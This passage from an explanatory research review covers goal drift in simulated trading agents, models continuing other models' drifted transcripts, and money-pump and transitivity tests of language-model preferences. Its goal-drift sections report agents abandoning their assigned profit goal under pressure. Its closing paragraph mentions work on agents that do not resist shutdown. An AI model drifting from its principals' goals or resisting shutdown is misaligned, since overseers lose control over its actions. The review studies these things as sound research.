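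Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. On their own, all the newer models stayed on goal for 30 steps despite messages urging them to care about emissions instead of profits. The researchers then had each newer model continue, for ten steps, a single run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. In other tests, GPT-4o mini had switched goals after 16 or 32 steps, and the newer model took over ten steps later. In another test, each model continued its own 15-step history of maximising profits after the researchers had rewritten the system prompt to demand low emissions.

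| Model | Returned to the goal after GPT-4o mini's drift under pressure | After a switch at step 16 | After a switch at step 32 | Adopted the new goal after its own history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | No | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | No | No | No | Yes |
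| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No |

"Yes" means the model recovered consistently over repeated runs, and "No" covers anything from partial recovery to making the drift worse. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept buying the wrong stocks after the first takeover. The thinking versions of Gemini and Claude, which reason at length before acting, usually identified the right goal but didn't fully carry it out. After the switch at step 32, most models put new money into the right stocks but kept the ones they already held. Only GPT-5.1 recovered in every test.

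Menon and colleagues score drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget

If the account is fully invested, the score is the share held in the wrong stocks. It describes the account, not the latest decision, so a model that takes over a drifted account starts with a high score. Putting new money into the right stocks lowers the score, but the model can bring it to zero only by selling the wrong ones. A model that runs its own account for 30 steps never has to do this, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the record.

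Comparing the newer models with one another is fairer, because they all took over the same account with the same transcript. GPT-5.1 recovered, so the task was possible. But this comparison, like relay evaluation, shows how models differ in one situation, not how one model responds to two histories.

### Copying the record or following instructions

Much of the drift depends on the instructions. In Arike and colleagues' simulation, agents told only to maximise profits drifted under pressure, with scores for drift through action between 0.51 and 0.93. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted the most. Adding a few sentences that told the model to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore emissions greatly reduced drift in every model. GPT-5-mini recovered from GPT-4o mini's drift only when the prompt made clear that its budget included the stocks it already held, which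 the earlier wording had presumably left unclear.

A general tendency to obey the system prompt explains less. Menon and colleagues put the profit goal in the system prompt and then had the user ask for low emissions, with no history in between. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it was among the models most easily misled by an inherited transcript. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, but they readily adopted a rewritten system prompt after 15 steps of doing the opposite.

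Arike and colleagues looked for evidence of copying by changing the record of the first phase. In one version, they replaced the whole phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Almost all the drift scores were much lower. Since the researchers still measured unsold stocks, the agents presumably held the same kind of portfolio as before. If so, this is the closest either study comes to a matched comparison, and it suggests that the content of the record, rather than its length or the portfolio alone, caused much of the drift. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be an exception, because it still failed to sell.

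In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the model's replies and tool calls with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of random strings in the context, and the models that had drifted most before tended to be affected most. This is good evidence that models continue patterns in their context, because writing nonsense is not a plausible goal. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a model that copies random strings makes no trades, and the scoring counts this as drift just as it counts buying the wrong stocks. Most of the correlations between the two sets of results were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

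Models also continued each other's first phases. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's transcripts than after its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had never drifted through action before, sometimes did after GPT-4o mini's transcripts. Most of these differences weren't statistically significant either, and a large gap between the two models remained whichever transcript they read. Copying could explain these results, but Claude's transcripts may also have contained useful reminders of the real goal.

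Much of the effect disappeared in a different environment. Menon and colleagues had models order the queue in a hospital emergency room, with instructions to put insured patients first and pressure to put the sickest first. When models took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted under pressure, only Qwen3-235B remained noticeably off its goal. The researchers think this is because the task was simpler. The state that the model inherits is probably part of the explanation too, since a model can fix the whole queue by sorting it once but needs many sales to repair a trading account.

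An experimenter could separate the effect of the account from that of the record by starting one model at step 30 with the same stocks, cash, prices and messages but one of two transcripts. In one, the earlier trades pursue the wrong goal. In the other, they pursue the right goal until an outside event, such as a merger with another fund, fills the account with the wrong stocks. If the model sells equally fast in both cases, the account explains the drift. If it sells more slowly after the first transcript, the experimenter could tell it that another manager made those trades. A similar change removed the effect in Kumaran and colleagues' quiz.

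## Will language models pay to go round in a circle?

An experimenter can look for circular preferences in a language model in two ways. One is to ask it, in separate prompts, to choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A, and check whether the answers form a circle. The other is to run the costly-cycle test and see which trades the model accepts.

Circular answers are weaker evidence than completed trades that a model will pay to go round in a circle. A model that gives circular answers may still refuse the last trade, because it predicts where the offers are leading or because the fee outweighs its preference. A model with consistent answers may also accept every trade simply because it tends to agree.

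Three teams tested transitivity in language models between 2024 and 2026 by collecting answers to separate questions. None of them offered the models trades or charged a fee, so their results can show that a money pump might work but not that a model would pay.

### Circles in separate answers

The earliest of the three, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024), tested two models that are now old, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The researchers asked each model which of two cards it would rather have at a given point in Dominion, a card game in which players build up a deck. For each wording of the question, they drew 50 random sets of six cards, asked about every pair in each set and counted the circles in the answers. The models ran at temperature 0, so there was almost no randomness in their answers.

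GPT-4 had far fewer circles than GPT-3.5-turbo, but counting circles exaggerates how inconsistent a model is. Suppose a model ranks six cards in a perfect order, except that it prefers the sixth card to the first. That one answer creates 15 circles, because it forms a circle with every selection of one or more of the four cards in between. A fairer measure is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to remove every circle. The researchers considered this measure but found it too hard to compute, although six cards have only 720 possible orders to check.

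The researchers then showed each model circles in its own preferences and asked whether to keep or remove them. GPT-4 chose to remove them every time, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. The researchers worry that a model that revises its preferences on reflection might also revise the ones its developers wanted it to have. But a model can agree that circular preferences are a fault without changing how it chooses, and the researchers did not test whether GPT-4's later choices changed.

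Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on gambles that earlier researchers had used to test transitivity in people. One set runs in four small steps from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in the odds will take the larger prize when comparing neighbours, but may choose the better odds when comparing the two ends, which would make their preferences circular.

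The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. Each choice was a one-token answer, made without access to the others. They then tested weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model for each combination of language model, gamble set and format. In the mixture model, the agent draws a new transitive ranking for each choice.

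Of the 600 resulting Bayes factors, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten of these concerned the mixture model and one weak stochastic transitivity. Seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct, and all 11 came from models that Meta had trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions. Six came from prompts that gave the odds as percentages and put a dollar sign before the prize, although the format doesn't change what a gamble is worth.

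*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve open-weight and proprietary models that answer without reasoning first. The models chose between investment portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% and another with 12% and 20%. For each set of three portfolios, the researchers checked whether the third comparison agreed with the first two. Transitivity held "at or near perfect rationality".

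Two numbers describe each of these options, so a model can stay consistent by applying one simple rule to them. The results may not carry over to choices with no obvious common scale. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) examined such choices but did not test for circles. Models could pick 1, 2 or 3 points, but 3 points came with a drawback, such as shutdown or deletion, with a severity from 0 to 10. In a further version, 2 points came with free time. The researchers found no detectable trade-off in 54.2% of the 48 combinations of model and outcome. That doesn't make those models incoherent, since a model that gives the drawback no weight or treats it as unreal can consistently take the 3 points.

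### Broader tests of consistency

Andrews describes several studies that found more inconsistency. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested whether models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence). They found widespread violations, but models that used more reasoning tokens did substantially better. This suggests that one-token experiments may underestimate how consistent models can be.

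Their result doesn't conflict with the near-perfect transitivity that Buchanan and Foster found. An agent can violate independence, for example, without going round a simple circle of swaps. People who show the common ratio effect violate independence, but they may still rank all the gambles in a consistent order.

Researchers disagree about whether models become more coherent as they grow. Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models have more coherent values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) then stress-tested this claim and found substantial incoherence remaining, so Andrews regards the question as unsettled.

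In another experiment Andrews reviews, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods and checked its purchases against GARP, the consistency condition behind the money pump index. Cutting every budget by 0.3% when comparing baskets would, on average, have removed the contradictions. Human subjects did worse in comparable experiments, but the test used few budgets and only two goods. Wen (2025) found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its consistency.

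Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) come closest to actual trading. Andrews reports their finding that anyone can exploit a model's inconsistent answers directly, by constructing money pumps from its intransitive preferences and *Dutch books* (sets of bets that lose money whatever happens) from its incoherent probabilities. They also worked on correcting the models' answers afterwards. Constructing a pump shows that a trader would profit if the model stood by its answers when offered real trades, but only running the trades can show whether it does.

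### Must a next-word predictor go in circles?

Some of these models had almost no circular preferences, but Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that such preferences are built into how language models work. Goldstein assumes that the probabilities a model gives to possible next words are *semantically coherent*, meaning that they reflect how likely the model takes the underlying claims to be, and that the model is uncertain which ranking of the options is right. Goldstein then considers such a model choosing between two of three actions by *greedy selection*, which means always giving the more probable answer.

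The table gives his example, next to another that I have made up for comparison.

| Ranking, best first | Goldstein's example | A more evenly spread example |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 40% | 25% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 15% |
| B, A, C | 0% | 15% |
| B, C, A | 20% | 15% |
| C, A, B | 20% | 15% |
| C, B, A | 20% | 15% |
| **Probability of choosing A over B** | 60% | 55% |
| **Probability of choosing B over C** | 60% | 55% |
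| **Probability of choosing C over A** | 60% | 45% |

In Goldstein's example, greedy selection gives A over B, B over C and C over A, so a trader could lead the model through a series of trades back to where it started. Each ranking in the list is consistent, but the majority preferences across them form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox from voting theory, with rankings in place of voters.

Goldstein claims that the result doesn't depend on his particular numbers, and that spreading the probability over enough rankings guarantees a circle. The right-hand column is a counterexample. The model there is uncertain among all six rankings and gives none more than 25%, but it chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, which is a consistent order. By a standard result in voting theory, if every way of dividing the probability among the six rankings were equally likely, the chance of a circle would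 be one in sixteen. Circles become more likely with more options, but still aren't guaranteed.

Buchanan and Foster's analysis explains why. A language model computes a score for each possible next word, and the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A, B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B))/τ))

where u is the score and τ is the temperature. If each option keeps the same score whatever it is compared with, the model chooses A more than half the time exactly when u(A) is greater than u(B). Scores are numbers, and numbers can't go round in a circle, as in the proof about fixed values. This holds for any number of options and however uncertain the model is. A circle under greedy selection therefore requires scores that shift from one question to the next.

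Song and colleagues' data fit this reply. Goldstein's assumption that a model's answers reflect a spread of consistent rankings is the mixture model under another name, and it fitted best for most of the Llama models. His conclusion requires violations of weak stochastic transitivity, for which they found substantial evidence in only one of 300 tests. (Some of the other 299 may have been inconclusive.)

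Goldstein's second argument is about models that sample their answers instead of always giving the most probable one. Such a model can sometimes complete a circle by chance, like the agent described earlier whose ranking varied at random. This is correct, but the circle comes from noise and doesn't require circular preferences.

Goldstein also considers whether a model could avoid circles by being certain about its preferences, or by making some of its probabilities depend on its other answers. He argues that either would make its predictions worse, because training rewards models for predicting varied human text. This is a reason to expect uncertainty, but the right-hand column shows that uncertainty isn't enough to produce circles.

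### When the trader chooses the order

A trader may be able to money-pump a model even if its preferences are consistent. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within the menu could change how much a model valued it, and that adding a third portfolio clearly worse than the other two could change how strongly the model preferred one of those two to the other. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, and the effects appeared only when the options were almost equally good.

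Suppose a model's scores for A, B and C are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and whichever item the prompt lists first gains 0.3. A trader who always lists the new item first can get the model to pay to go round the circle in either direction, if the fees are small enough.

| Trade | Score of new item minus old | With the bonus for being first |
|---|---|---|
| A for B | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| B for C | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| C for A | −0.2 | +0.1 |
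| A for C | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| C for B | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| B for A | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Under greedy selection the model accepts all six trades, so it looks like an agent with a habit of accepting. Song and colleagues asked every question in both orders and pooled the answers. This is the right way to find out what a model prefers, but it hides this weakness. Experimenters running actual trades should therefore vary the order of the options in the prompt.

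### A new conversation for each offer, or one long one

In all three transitivity experiments, the model answered each question without seeing its earlier answers. Goldstein argues that this matters because, if a single conversation contains all the questions, the model can read that it has chosen A over B and B over C, and could in principle then choose A over C. He compares this with resolute choice.

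He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. The same model might form different preferences in different conversations, depending on how it answered the first few questions, and be perfectly consistent within each.

Comparing a fresh context with a continuous one is a route test. Suppose a model started with A and ten coins, then paid one coin to swap A for B and another to swap B for C. It now holds C and eight coins, and the trader offers A for one more coin. In the fresh context, the prompt describes only the present state and the offer. In the continuous one, the model can also read that it started with A. The item, the coins and the offer are the same in both, so a reliable difference in how often the model accepts shows that its choice depends on its history.

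| Completes the circle in fresh contexts? | Completes it in one conversation? | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | A consistent ranking, or a habit of refusing |
| Yes | No | The model notices the circle or sticks to a plan, and so acts on its history |
| No | Yes | The model copies its earlier acceptances, or wants to complete the trip |
| Yes | Yes | A circular ranking, a liking for swaps, or a habit of accepting |

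Goldstein's argument shows only that a model in a continuous conversation could avoid the circle, and some evidence on context suggests that it might not. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B almost always stuck to an answer it could see, which should prevent it from reversing a choice by accident. But the last trade in a circle doesn't reverse any single earlier choice, so the model has to work out that the trade would undo the previous two together. A model that tends to continue patterns, as some did in Arike and colleagues' experiment with random strings, may instead accept the third trade because it accepted the first two.

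A continuous conversation also contains more text and may make it obvious that the trader is running a test. The experimenter can control for length by including a record of unrelated trades. The experimenter can also add one sentence to a fresh context, such as "You started with A and ten coins". If that sentence alone stops the model from completing the circle, the model doesn't need to see its own earlier choices to stop. Song and colleagues suggest testing preferences over a history of choices as a next step.

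An AI agent that manages an account may start a new conversation every day while the account carries over. If a trader waits for a new conversation before making each offer, the model will have no record of its earlier trades, so it might accept a last trade that it would have refused in a single conversation. Including a log of past trades in every prompt would prevent this, provided the model uses the log.

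Goldstein sees a possible benefit for safety. If a powerful AI turned against people, they could drain its resources by repeatedly offering it circular trades, even if it knew it could be exploited. He adds that keeping conversations short might help for the same reason. But the plan requires an AI that keeps no record of its trades and has circular preferences about things it controls. The transitivity results suggest that such preferences may be rare, and an AI that could manage large resources would probably keep a record.

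### Scoring models for consistency

Andrews proposes measuring inconsistency and training models to reduce it. A developer would generate artificial choice problems, collect the model's answers and calculate a penalty for contradictions. No one needs to know the right answers, because the penalty depends only on whether the model's answers are consistent with each other. The developer could report the penalty as a score or add it to the training objective.

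For probabilities, the penalty is the profit that the best Dutch book would guarantee for each dollar staked. Write pᵢ for the probability the model gives to event i, and bᵢ for the stake on it, which is negative if the trader bets against the event. The penalty is

L(p) = the maximum over b of the minimum over outcomes of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

where 1ᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't.

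In an example from Goldstein, events A and B can't both happen, and a model splits its probability among three forecasts. With greedy selection, it gives the most probable answer to each question.

| | Weight | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second forecast | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third forecast | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
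| Model's answers | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The model's answers contradict each other, since the chance of A or B should be the sum of the other two. A trader can sell the model a $1 bet on A for 30 cents and a $1 bet on B for 40 cents, then buy from it a $1 bet on "A or B" for 30 cents. Whatever happens, the model's two bets pay what it owes on the third, so it loses 40 cents. That is about 13 cents for each dollar staked, and no other set of bets on these events would make it lose more per dollar, so L(p) is 0.133. A person who averaged the three forecasts would give the answers in the last row, for which the penalty is zero.

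For purchases, the penalty is based on how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove the contradictions, as in the GPT-3.5 experiment. A third penalty is based on whether a model's investments fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function.

The theorems behind these penalties work in both directions. A model whose behaviour fits some set of probabilities or some utility function gets a penalty of zero, and a model with a penalty of zero has behaviour that fits one. Tests of a single axiom can't guarantee this. (For purchases, the guarantee needs some further conditions, such as prices drawn at random.)

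Andrews advises giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, because a model acting as a cautious forecaster need not agree with the same model in another role. He also recommends describing each problem in several ways and counting contradictions between the versions, which would penalise a model whose choices change when a dollar sign appears.

His proof for purchases assumes that each choice depends only on the prices and income in that problem. A model that could read its earlier answers would break this assumption, so the developer should ask each question in a fresh context. Training on this penalty would therefore directly test Goldstein's claim that next-word predictors can't be consistent across separate prompts.

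Some evidence suggests that training can make models more consistent, at least in their probabilities. Andrews reports that Chandak and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to forecast real events reduced its inconsistencies, even though the training didn't target them. Paleka and colleagues (2025) found that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. This is some evidence against Goldstein's view that consistency comes at the expense of accuracy, although he means accuracy in predicting text.

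### Consistent about what?

Andrews stresses that consistency doesn't determine a model's goals. A model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and goals, so he proposes using the penalties alongside other training signals. All twelve of Buchanan and Foster's models were averse to risk, but to different degrees, and the researchers could also fine-tune an open model to preset levels of risk aversion with high precision. A consistency penalty would not favour one level over another.

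Standard expected utility theory rules out ambiguity aversion, the preference for known odds over unknown ones, so a penalty based on its axioms would train models not to have that preference. Andrews notes that some people might want an AI system to have it, and he points to weaker axioms that allow it.

The penalties could also remove preferential gaps, which some researchers want agents to have. An agent with a preferential gap between A and B might choose B over A in one prompt and A-minus over B in another. Petersen's rule would prevent this within a single conversation, but in a fresh context the agent has no record of what it has turned down. The penalty would count the two choices as a contradiction, because together they seem to show that the agent prefers A-minus to A. Training would then push the agent towards a complete ranking, which Thornley and colleagues are trying to avoid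 in order to design agents that don't resist being shut down.
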